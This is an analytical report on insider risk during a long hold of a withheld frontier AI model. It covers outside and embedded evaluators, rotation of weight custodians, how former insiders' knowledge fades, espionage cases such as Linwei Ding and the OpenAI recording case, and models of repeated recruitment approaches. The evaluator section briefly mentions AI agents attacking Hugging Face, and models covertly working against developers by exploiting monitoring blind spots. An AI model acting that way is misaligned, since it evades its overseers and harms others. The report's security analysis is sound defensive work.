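Government testers have generally worked with the running model. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. They tested the model's biological, cyber and software abilities before release and tried to get past its safeguards, none of which requires a copy of the weights. The American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A government can vet its testers more deeply than a company can vet its staff, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need government help with vetting.

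Outside testing may not stay voluntary. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties in four areas of risk and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. Under such a law, a developer might have to give testers access to a model before deciding whether to withhold it.

Auditors often need only documents. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A reader of that chapter may learn a lot about what the model can do without learning anything about where its weights are, and so stays outside the pool. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is due to evaluate models and test them adversarially, which requires access to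 the running model. Anthropic chose both reviewers. The number of auditors will probably grow, because the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer but for another organisation. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to granting this access unilaterally, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow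 Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The access was to be permanent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), so people will come and go in these posts as they do in any others.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It would instead show that information to outside evaluators, starting with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. These evaluators are insiders by design, because they have access to material that Anthropic considers too sensitive for the public.

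Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Excluding the architecture is sensible for a long hold, because a departing evaluator could otherwise take knowledge of it with them.

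OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. Depending on the task, assessors may get model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to an OpenAI statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Permission to run a checkpoint is much less dangerous than permission to copy its files, and OpenAI does not distinguish between the two in its statement. But the company's protocols include a secure on-site environment, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

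Goodfire probably comes closest to the weights. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will analyse OpenAI's models while they train. The SL5 draft lists both interpretability research and training as work that needs direct access to the weights. METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring, and Apollo will examine whether the company would notice a model working covertly against its developers. Both may learn of blind spots that would interest an intelligence service, since a human thief might be able to use some of the same ones as a misbehaving AI system.

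OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine objects that a company shouldn't choose its own examiners. But the approval also helps protect the weights, because it lets OpenAI turn down someone with worrying foreign ties. One way to serve both independence and security would be to let the developer reject a person on stated security grounds and let the evaluator publish the number of rejections.

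### Is the scrutiny worth the exposure?

Most critics of these programmes want more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but said it fell short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He later extended the criticism to both companies and attributed the shortfall to their wish to protect intellectual property (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

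Narrow access limits what an evaluator can give away, but it also makes the evaluation worse. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that METR's team of six at Anthropic was too small to audit a frontier developer, and that Anthropic should add evaluators as its models improve.

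The added exposure depends on how long each evaluator stays. A permanent team of six with turnover of 20 per cent a year would involve about eleven people over a four-year hold. Replacing the whole team every four months would raise the total to 72. That is still well below the 400 newcomers to contractor and data-centre posts in the invented example, although some evaluators would know far more than a typical technician.

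On balance, a small, stable team of outside evaluators looks worth having. Outside scrutiny is more valuable during a hold than at other times, because the public cannot test the model and few customers, if any, can report its failures. Evaluators can also check whether the developer follows its own security rules, which could reduce the danger from everyone else in the pool. They can do most of this with the running model and the company's records. The case for giving them files they can copy is weaker. A developer that mainly wants a smaller pool would gain more by running the model at fewer sites.

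### Why rotation can help or hurt

Krell also mentioned that the resident examiners at large banks rotate. Changing examiners keeps them from growing too close to the bank, but every change creates another former insider. Rotating custodians adds former insiders in the same way. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce advice on dual authorisation from the security controls catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which says organisations should consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation gives two people less time together to discover a shared grievance and to trust each other with a crime.

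The advice does not specify how many people should take part. The pool stays at six if the same six custodians keep changing partners, but grows to thirty in four years if new people replace all six every year.

Changing partners makes it more likely, over time, that two corrupt custodians will work together. Suppose an intelligence service has recruited two of the six custodians, and any two custodians together can release the weights. If the developer divides the six into fixed pairs at random, the chance that the two recruits are paired is 20 per cent, because each has five possible partners. If the developer instead draws a new pair at random for every shift, there are fifteen possible pairs, so the chance is one in fifteen each time. Over 50 shifts, the chance that the two work together at least once is 1 − (14/15)^50, or about 97 per cent.

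The average number of corrupt shifts is the same under both arrangements, even though rotation looks much worse. Three fixed pairs that divide the work equally do about seventeen shifts each, and a 20 per cent chance of seventeen corrupt shifts averages out at 3.3. Random draws also produce an average of 3.3, scattered over the 50 shifts. Which arrangement is riskier depends on how many consecutive shifts a theft needs. The table assumes that fixed pairs work their shifts in blocks.

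| Consecutive shifts the theft needs | Fixed pairs | New random pair each shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 97% |
| 2 | 20% | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3% |

Rotation therefore protects much better against a theft that takes a week than against one that takes an evening. A developer can make rotation more useful by slowing theft down, for example with the physical limit that the SL5 draft would place on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The example also leaves out the main purpose of NIST's advice because it starts with two people who are already corrupt, whereas in practice rotation may keep the second person honest.

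A long hold weakens the protection. At one shift a week, 50 shifts take about a year. Over four years the two would share about thirteen shifts, and the chance of their never meeting on duty would be roughly one in a million. An intelligence service willing to wait can count on a single shared shift. Three shared shifts in a row would still be unlikely, at about 5 per cent.

If nobody can predict which two people will be drawn for a shift, the thieves cannot choose when their two accomplices work together. If the developer draws the pair an hour beforehand, the thieves must either keep everything ready for months or improvise. If it publishes the roster a month ahead, they can plan around it. Whoever controls the draw can put the two accomplices together at will, so the person or program that makes it also becomes a target.

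Requiring a third person's approval on each shift would stop the two corrupt custodians from acting alone, so the service would have to recruit one more. With three corrupt custodians out of six, the chance that all three share at least one of 50 shifts is about 92 per cent. Three-person shifts would also require nine custodians if nobody is to work more often than before, which would lower that chance to about 45 per cent. However, more people would learn the job. If annual turnover were 45 per cent, about 25 people would have held it after four years, compared with 17 for a team of six. Using a guard who can watch and raise the alarm but holds no key would avoid training extra custodians, although the guard would still know where the weights are.

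## What can a former insider still give away?

When a custodian resigns, the developer can close their accounts, cancel their hardware key, and collect their badge and laptop the same day. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a formal departure procedure in which the company revokes access to rooms and systems, recovers devices and storage media, gets confirmation that the person has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their continuing obligations. The developer can revoke access and recover its own devices without the leaver's help. For data in personal accounts, it depends largely on the leaver's honesty, and reminding them of their obligations does not recover any information they still have.

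Some former insiders still work at the company but have changed duties, like fifty of the 490 in the invented example. For them, the developer has to find and remove individual permissions, which is easier to get wrong than closing a whole account.

A former custodian still knows about the site, the alarms and their colleagues' troubles. They may later learn from colleagues who are still friends that, for example, the files have moved. Anyone who did research also leaves with algorithmic insights.

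A former insider can reveal an algorithmic insight to an intelligence service just by explaining it, but if the service wants the weights, a former custodian's knowledge can only help it break in or recruit a current insider.

### Insights leave more easily than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights. They took 38 from RAND's 2024 study of model weights and added six, including "risks from former employees" and elicitation, in which someone steers an innocent-seeming conversation towards secrets. Twenty specialists took part in a workshop in May 2025 and judged how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker. They thought several were feasible even for the weakest class, roughly one amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. These included getting insights from former employees, because such attacks exploit human and procedural failures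 at the developer and need little technical skill. The participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, the practice of getting secrets by recruiting or manipulating people.

These ratings measure whether an attack could work, not how often people try it. Only three participants listed expertise in attacks through people, and only one listed expertise in AI research. An amateur can easily invite a former researcher for a drink, but still has to find one who knows something valuable and is willing to talk about it.

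Insights are harder to contain than weights, partly because they are smaller. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, whereas insights are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. According to workshop participants, even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Former employees may not realise that something they know is secret. They also know which experiments failed, and sharing this can save a rival from repeating them.

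Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stealing the weights gives a thief one model, whereas a better training method can improve every later model a rival builds. The method may therefore be worth more to a well-equipped rival than any single model. A small criminal group could do little with it except sell it.

Insights also go out of date. The RAND team cite research showing that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued through a four-year hold, the requirement would halve six times, and a rival could match the withheld model with one sixty-fourth of the original computing power, without stealing anything. This average is a poor guide to any one technique. Some techniques give their owner a lead of a few weeks, while others might stay valuable for years if nobody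 else discovers them.

### Linwei Ding's files from Google

Some people copy files before they leave. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

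The files described the machines that train models: Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a networking component called SmartNIC. They included no model weights. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and a later indictment alleged more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages.

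Around June 2022, weeks after the first upload, Ding was reportedly discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company said it had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

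On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

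The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies, including MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that it accused of funding Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied having invested.

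Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the 2025 indictment of Ding as their example of the risk from former employees. The example fits only partly, because Ding uploaded everything while he still worked at Google. A search of his belongings on his last day would have come nineteen months after the first upload. The case is also weak evidence about recruitment by a state because, as the judgment stands, it concerns a man starting a business.

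The case is still relevant to a model hold. Ding uploaded documents gradually over almost a year, which would be much harder to do with terabytes of weights. But a site plan, an access list or a description of the alarms is no larger than the files he took. A former insider who has such documents can hand over exact details long after their memory has faded.

### Pelton, Howard and Mallory

Intelligence agencies have dealt for much longer with people who leave and then sell what they know. Three American cases differ in how long the person had been gone and how much they had to rely on memory.

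| Person | Former employer | Time since access ended | What still had value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Pelton | NSA | 6 months at first contact, 3½ years at a later questioning | Knowledge of which Soviet communications the agency intercepted, and how |
| Edward Lee Howard | CIA | About 16 months | Knowledge of the CIA's operations and sources in Moscow |
| Kevin Mallory | CIA, and later US intelligence contractor | More than 4 years | Classified documents, including information on human sources |

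Pelton spent fourteen years at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He resigned in July 1979, deep in money trouble, and contacted the Soviet embassy in Washington in January 1980. He brought no documents, but Soviet officers questioned him at length in Vienna that year and again in 1983, and paid him about $35,000 in all. His best-known disclosure was Operation Ivy Bells, in which American submarines had placed a recording device on a Soviet military cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. The NSA could cancel Pelton's pass, but the device had to stay on the cable to work, so what he remembered about it was still accurate. The FBI had recorded his call to the embassy but could not identify him until a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, described him in 1985. A court sentenced him to life in prison the following year.

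Yurchenko also exposed Howard. The CIA had trained Howard for a posting in Moscow but dismissed him in May 1983, before he went, because of what he revealed in polygraph tests. American investigators concluded that he met KGB officers in Austria in September 1984. In June 1985 the KGB arrested Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer who had given the CIA Soviet military secrets for years, and the Soviet authorities later executed him. Many accounts blame Howard for the arrest. He denied it and fled to the Soviet Union in 1985, so no court tested the evidence. It is also hard to say how much of the damage Howard did, because Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer, was selling names to the KGB by then. Still, a source's identity remains valuable as long as the source is in place, and Tolkachev was still in place two years after Howard's dismissal.

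Mallory was a CIA case officer in the 1990s and later an intelligence contractor. He lost his access to secrets in 2012 and began dealing with Chinese intelligence in early 2017, when he was in debt. He had kept classified documents, which he scanned onto a memory card, and he received about $25,000. A jury convicted him in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to twenty years in 2019. His case shows that a service may pay for material more than four years after a person's access ends. Because Mallory had documents, his case is weaker evidence than Pelton's of what a former insider can give away from memory.

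These cases cannot show how long knowledge usually stays useful, because courts don't hear about people whose information was worthless by the time anyone asked for it. The time of first contact also depends more on when the person needed money, or when a service found them, than on when their knowledge expired. But the three cases do show that a former insider can still do harm more than a few months after leaving.

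### How fast does useful knowledge fade?

The earlier calculation counted a person who left yesterday and one who left four years ago as equal. A simple correction is to let each former insider's knowledge lose value at a steady rate *d*. In a year *a*N people leave their posts, where *a* is the turnover rate and N the number of posts. If K stands for the number of useful former insiders, K rises by *a*N a year through departures and falls by *d*K a year through fading. Starting from zero, after T years it is:

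K = (*a*N/*d*)(1 − e^(−*d*T))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The half-life, the time in which knowledge loses half its value, is 0.693/*d*. K is a weighted count, so two people who have each lost half of their useful knowledge count as one.

At first, K grows almost as fast as the plain headcount. Later, the knowledge that fades each year approaches the amount new leavers add, so K levels off at *a*N/*d*. In the invented example, 122.5 people leave their posts each year.

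| Half-life of knowledge | After 4 years | After 8 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 1 year | 166 | 176 | 177 |
| 2 years | 265 | 331 | 353 |
| 5 years | 376 | 592 | 884 |
| No fading | 490 | 980 | None |

If knowledge has a half-life of one year, the 490 former insiders know as much that is still useful as about 166 people who have just left, and extending the hold from four years to eight adds the equivalent of only ten more. With a half-life of five years, the equivalent is about 376 people, and the extra four years add 216. To estimate how much worse a long hold is than a short one, a developer therefore needs to estimate the half-life as well as the turnover rate.

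Fading knowledge also changes the earlier comparison of exposure. After eight years, former insiders had accumulated 3,920 person-years and current insiders 2,000. If each person-year is weighted by the knowledge that remains, the former insiders' total falls to about 1,160 with a half-life of one year, well below the current insiders' total. With a half-life of five years, it falls to about 2,800, which is still higher. Once K has levelled off, the former insiders' weighted total grows linearly instead of with the square of time.

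The formula leaves out anyone who loses access just as the hold begins, such as the 270 people in the earlier example of a cut from 300 to 30. After four years, they would count as about 17 people with a half-life of one year, or about 155 with a half-life of five. These totals would need to be added to the figures in the table.

No one appears to have measured the half-life of a former insider's knowledge about an AI developer, and a single number can only be a rough average because some facts go out of date faster than others. A password is useless once the developer changes it. A vault's location stays accurate until somebody moves the contents, while a colleague's gambling problem may last for decades. Former insiders' memories also become less precise, even if nothing at the company changes.

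### Do former insiders hardly matter?

Former insiders can still help attackers steal a model's weights by telling them where to start with other attacks on RAND's list, such as bribery, extortion and break-ins. They may have little else to offer once the developer has replaced the keys, moved the files and changed the approval procedure. RAND's original list of attacks on weights did not include former employees, and the new report treats that category as specific to insights. This is reasonable for direct theft, since nobody can memorise terabytes of data.

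Regularly changing sites, keys and procedures reduces the number of former insiders with current knowledge. Suppose the developer in the invented example replaces all three every two years, and nothing else makes the old knowledge fade. The number rises to 245, drops to zero at the change, and then starts rising again. Over four years it averages 122.5, half the average without a change.

During a hold, however, a developer has reasons to leave the weights where they are. The weights of a model that nobody uses do not change, and they may sit in the same encrypted store for years. Moving them means handling the files again, with some risk of interception, and reveals their location to people at a second site. If the new site has 200 contractor and data-centre posts, filled by people who have never worked near the model, the move adds 200 people to the cumulative pool. It also makes the old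 site's staff less useful to a thief, so it may still be worthwhile. But because a move creates new insiders, the developer may prefer to change keys and procedures more often than buildings.

A better argument for the sceptic is that former insiders mostly know the same things. Once one of them has told an intelligence service where the weights are, hearing it from a tenth adds little beyond confirmation. The 166 or 376 useful former insiders in the example therefore don't each hold a separate secret. For shared facts, a larger pool matters mainly because at least one person is more likely to talk.

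Personal ties do not overlap in the same way, since each former insider has different friends and knows different things about them. Moving the files does not affect these ties, but they fade as the friends leave their posts. In the invented example, employees' posts turn over at 45 per cent a year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, about 64 per cent of a former custodian's old colleagues are still in post after one year and about 17 per cent after four, or about eight from a team of fifty. A service looking for an introduction needs only one of them, and a friend who has left may know the successor.

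Lower turnover produces fewer former insiders, but each of them knows more of the people who still have access. If this knowledge fades only because people leave, then *d* equals *a*, and the upper limit *a*N/*d* is N. As sources of information about the current team, former members of a fifty-person team would then never be worth more than fifty people who had just left, however long the hold lasts and whatever the turnover rate. After four years, they would be worth about 42 such people at 45 per cent turnover and about 28 at 20 per cent.

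## How do intelligence services approach insiders, and do repeated approaches add up?

An intelligence service can often learn from public profiles who works or used to work at an AI company. It still has to find out who knows something useful and whether they would share it. Intelligence officers traditionally work through four steps: spotting, assessing, developing and asking. Each attempt to cultivate or recruit somebody is an approach, and if a model is withheld for several years, a service has time to make thousands of approaches. How much repeated approaches improve its chances of success depends mostly on why people refuse.

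### From spotting to asking

Spotting means finding people who have access or know somebody who does. An officer interested in a withheld model might begin with published researchers, conference speakers, and people whose online profiles mention storage, security or a particular data centre. The officer then assesses what each person can reach and what might persuade them to help. American officers traditionally sum up the motives as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego.

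The developing stage usually takes longest. The officer becomes a friend or a client and asks for small, harmless favours, such as a paid opinion on the chip market. Later requests are a little more sensitive, and the person may have accepted several payments and broken a confidentiality agreement before suspecting anything. In the asking stage, or pitch, the officer openly proposes secret cooperation. Some people never hear a pitch because they believe throughout that they are working for a consultancy.

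Doing all this in person is slow and risky. An officer who works from an embassy can develop only a few people at once, and the host government may expel the officer if one of them goes to the police. An officer who works online can do most of the spotting and assessing from another country. If a website closes the officer's fake profile, the officer can set up a new one in minutes.

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, set up a fake consultancy in 2018 and advertised jobs. He received more than 400 CVs, about 90 per cent of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances, according to the facts he admitted when he pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020. He also got at least three Americans to write reports for him, one of whom had told him about money troubles. These numbers don't give a success rate for the advertisements, because Yeo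 found some of his writers by contacting them directly on LinkedIn. A supposed headhunter also used LinkedIn to make first contact with Kevin Mallory, the former CIA officer who sold documents to China.

In June 2026 the FBI, MI5 (Britain's domestic security service) and their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, warned in a bulletin about Chinese spying through LinkedIn, as reported in South China Morning Post's *US and 'Five Eyes' allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026). According to Capital's *Spionaj chinez pe LinkedIn*, a Romanian account of the bulletin, Chinese military intelligence officers or their associates pose as consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertise for foreign-policy or defence analysts. They read the CVs, hold a video interview with questions about government contacts,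 and commission a trial report on a subject such as China's foreign relations. Then they move the conversation to an encrypted messaging service and ask for something more sensitive. They pay between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a report. China's embassy in London called the accusations completely false, according to Antena 3's *MI5 arată cum spionii chinezi păcălesc militari și angajați din guvernul britanic*.

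An officer who places an advertisement barely needs to spot anyone, because the applicants come forward. They want work or money, so the officer knows something about their motives before the first conversation. They also don't need secrets of their own. Federalna's *Kineski špijuni koriste LinkedIn kako bi ciljali britanske zvaničnike i vojne službenike* (2026) lists academics, journalists and freelancers with indirect access among the targets. The equivalents around an AI developer would be data contractors, outside evaluators and former staff who now work as consultants. Former insiders are particularly exposed to this method because advising on one's old industry is a normal way to earn a living.

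### How many approaches have governments counted?

Officials have given a few totals, which sound similar but do not count the same thing.

| Date | Source of the figure | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service | More than 10,000 | Germans whom Chinese intelligence targeted through LinkedIn |
| April 2021 | MI5 | At least 10,000 | British nationals whom fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached over five years |
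| October 2023 | Head of MI5 | Above 20,000 | "Cases" of a first online approach by Chinese actors |

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave the last of these figures at a meeting with his Five Eyes counterparts in California. *20,000 Britons Approached By Chinese Agents On LinkedIn, Says MI5 Head*, on Slashdot, quotes him as citing "above 20,000 cases where that initial approach has been made online". He compared this with 10,000 two and a half years earlier. If the two figures measured the same thing, MI5 would have found another 10,000 approaches in that time, or about eleven a day. But they may not, because the University of Portsmouth quotes McCallum describing the earlier total as disguised approaches from "foreign spies", without singling out China. Either figure may also reflect how hard MI5 was looking.

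It isn't clear how many people the 20,000 cases involved, either. The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale* reported them as more than 20,000 people, but if a service contacts one engineer five times, that could count as five cases. The difference matters a great deal for whether approaches add up. None of the totals shows how many approaches succeeded.

American agencies have warned about approaches to insiders without saying how many there have been. In April 2025, while the government was dismissing large numbers of staff, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the FBI and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency warned that Chinese intelligence was posing as consultancies, headhunters and think tanks to reach current and former federal employees. A month earlier, Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington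 think tank, had described a network of apparent front companies that advertised to people who had just lost government jobs. Reuters could not establish whether the Chinese government was behind the network. The June 2026 bulletin also seems to have described methods and targets without counting approaches.

No agency appears to have published a figure for AI companies. However, McCallum said foreign services were increasingly interested in promising start-ups and academic research, where staff may not think national security has anything to do with them.

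### What AI companies tell their staff

AI companies expect intelligence services to approach their employees. In training sessions, OpenAI has described a spy who keeps turning up at a playground with a child, befriends an OpenAI employee there and asks about work. People familiar with the training described this scenario to the Wall Street Journal, whose article Mint carried in October 2026. The scenario is a teaching example, and the article does not present it as a real event.

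OpenAI has also told staff that outsiders might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. To illustrate seduction, the trainers describe an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign service sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a red-haired woman, and finally a young man. The story shows how recruiters can assess a target by trial and error, since the service used each refusal to decide what to try next.

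OpenAI tells employees not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Hiding a logo makes employees slightly harder to spot, but an employee's LinkedIn profile may well name the company.

Some staff have also warned management. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, described his fear of Chinese infiltration in a 2023 memo to colleagues, according to The Indian Express. The memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

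### The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan

In the best-known recent case at an AI company, prosecutors accuse an engineer of secret recording but have not charged him with spying. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company dismissed him. Initial checks found no evidence that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*.

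Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using a device to intercept oral communications. The charge carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet ruled on the charge.

Prosecutors described the Saudi connection in filings submitted mainly to keep Alfozan in custody. They alleged that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. According to the filings, the royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, repeatedly tried to recruit him for it and asked when he would leave OpenAI. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", a common way to agree. But he said he would not leave until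 the shares in his pay package vested, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*.

In November, prosecutors alleged that they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on Alfozan's laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times. They also alleged that he had been in touch with the Saudi communications minister and had used OpenAI's Codex software to look for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials. The minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September, which suggests that some of their contact was quite open.

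Forlini (2026) reported in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* that, after the arrest, Alfozan's lawyer called the charge a surprise and said his client had been proud to work at OpenAI. His lawyers later described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and said the government had shown no evidence that he was working for Saudi intelligence. In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

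Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he thought Alfozan might flee. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. The day after his arrest, his wife and baby left the country on tickets that prosecutors said a Saudi military official had paid for. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

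By late November the government's position looked weaker. Prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

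Even if every allegation is true, the case isn't clear evidence that repeated approaches work. The messages that prosecutors quoted are about a job, and foreign governments can legally offer engineers jobs. Alfozan could have made the recordings at somebody's request, to impress a future employer, or for reasons of his own. Randy Watt, whose firm does security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no basis for the number, and it isn't certain that Alfozan was a spy.

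In 2022, a jury found that Saudi Arabia had recruited Ahmad Abouammo while he worked at Twitter, and convicted him of passing on private information about users who had criticised the kingdom. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

### Two ways that approaches could accumulate

Suppose that each approach has the same probability *p* of success, whoever receives it and whatever happened before. The chance that at least one of *k* approaches succeeds is:

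1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The chance that at least one of a hundred approaches succeeds is 9.5 per cent if *p*, the chance that any single approach succeeds, is 0.1 per cent, and 63 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent. On this model, a service that keeps trying for long enough will almost certainly succeed, even if it approaches only one person.

Suppose instead that 1 per cent of people always accept and the rest never do. A randomly chosen person still has a 1 per cent chance of accepting a first approach, but approaching the same person again is pointless because the answer will be the same. If a service approaches ten people ten times each, its chance of success is the chance that at least one of the ten is willing, which is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent. If it approaches a hundred people once each, the chance rises to 63 per cent, because only approaching new people improves the odds.

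Real people presumably fall somewhere in between. Some would be hard to persuade and others easier, so each refusal is a sign that the person is one of the harder ones. A simple formula covers the whole range. If the average chance at a first approach is 1 per cent, the chance that a person who has already refused *n* times accepts the next approach is:

0.01 × *h*/(*h* + *n*)

Here *h* is the number of refusals after which the chance has halved. The formula follows from assuming that individual chances have a beta distribution. If *h* is huge, refusals barely change the chance and approaches are effectively independent, as in the first model. If *h* is close to zero, a person who refuses once is almost certain to refuse again, as in the second.

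| How the service divides 100 approaches | Refusals change nothing | Chance halves after 10 refusals | Chance halves after 1 refusal | First refusal is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, once each | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 people, ten times each | 63% | 51% | 25% | 9.6% |
| 1 person, 100 times | 63% | 22% | 5% | 1% |

The top row is the same throughout because a first approach always has an average chance of 1 per cent. In the lower rows, the chance depends heavily on how stable people's answers are, which nobody seems to have measured for espionage. Across this range of models, approaching a hundred new people is at least as good for the service as approaching the same hundred people again. Staff turnover therefore helps the service even if refusals are final, because it keeps adding people whom nobody has approached.

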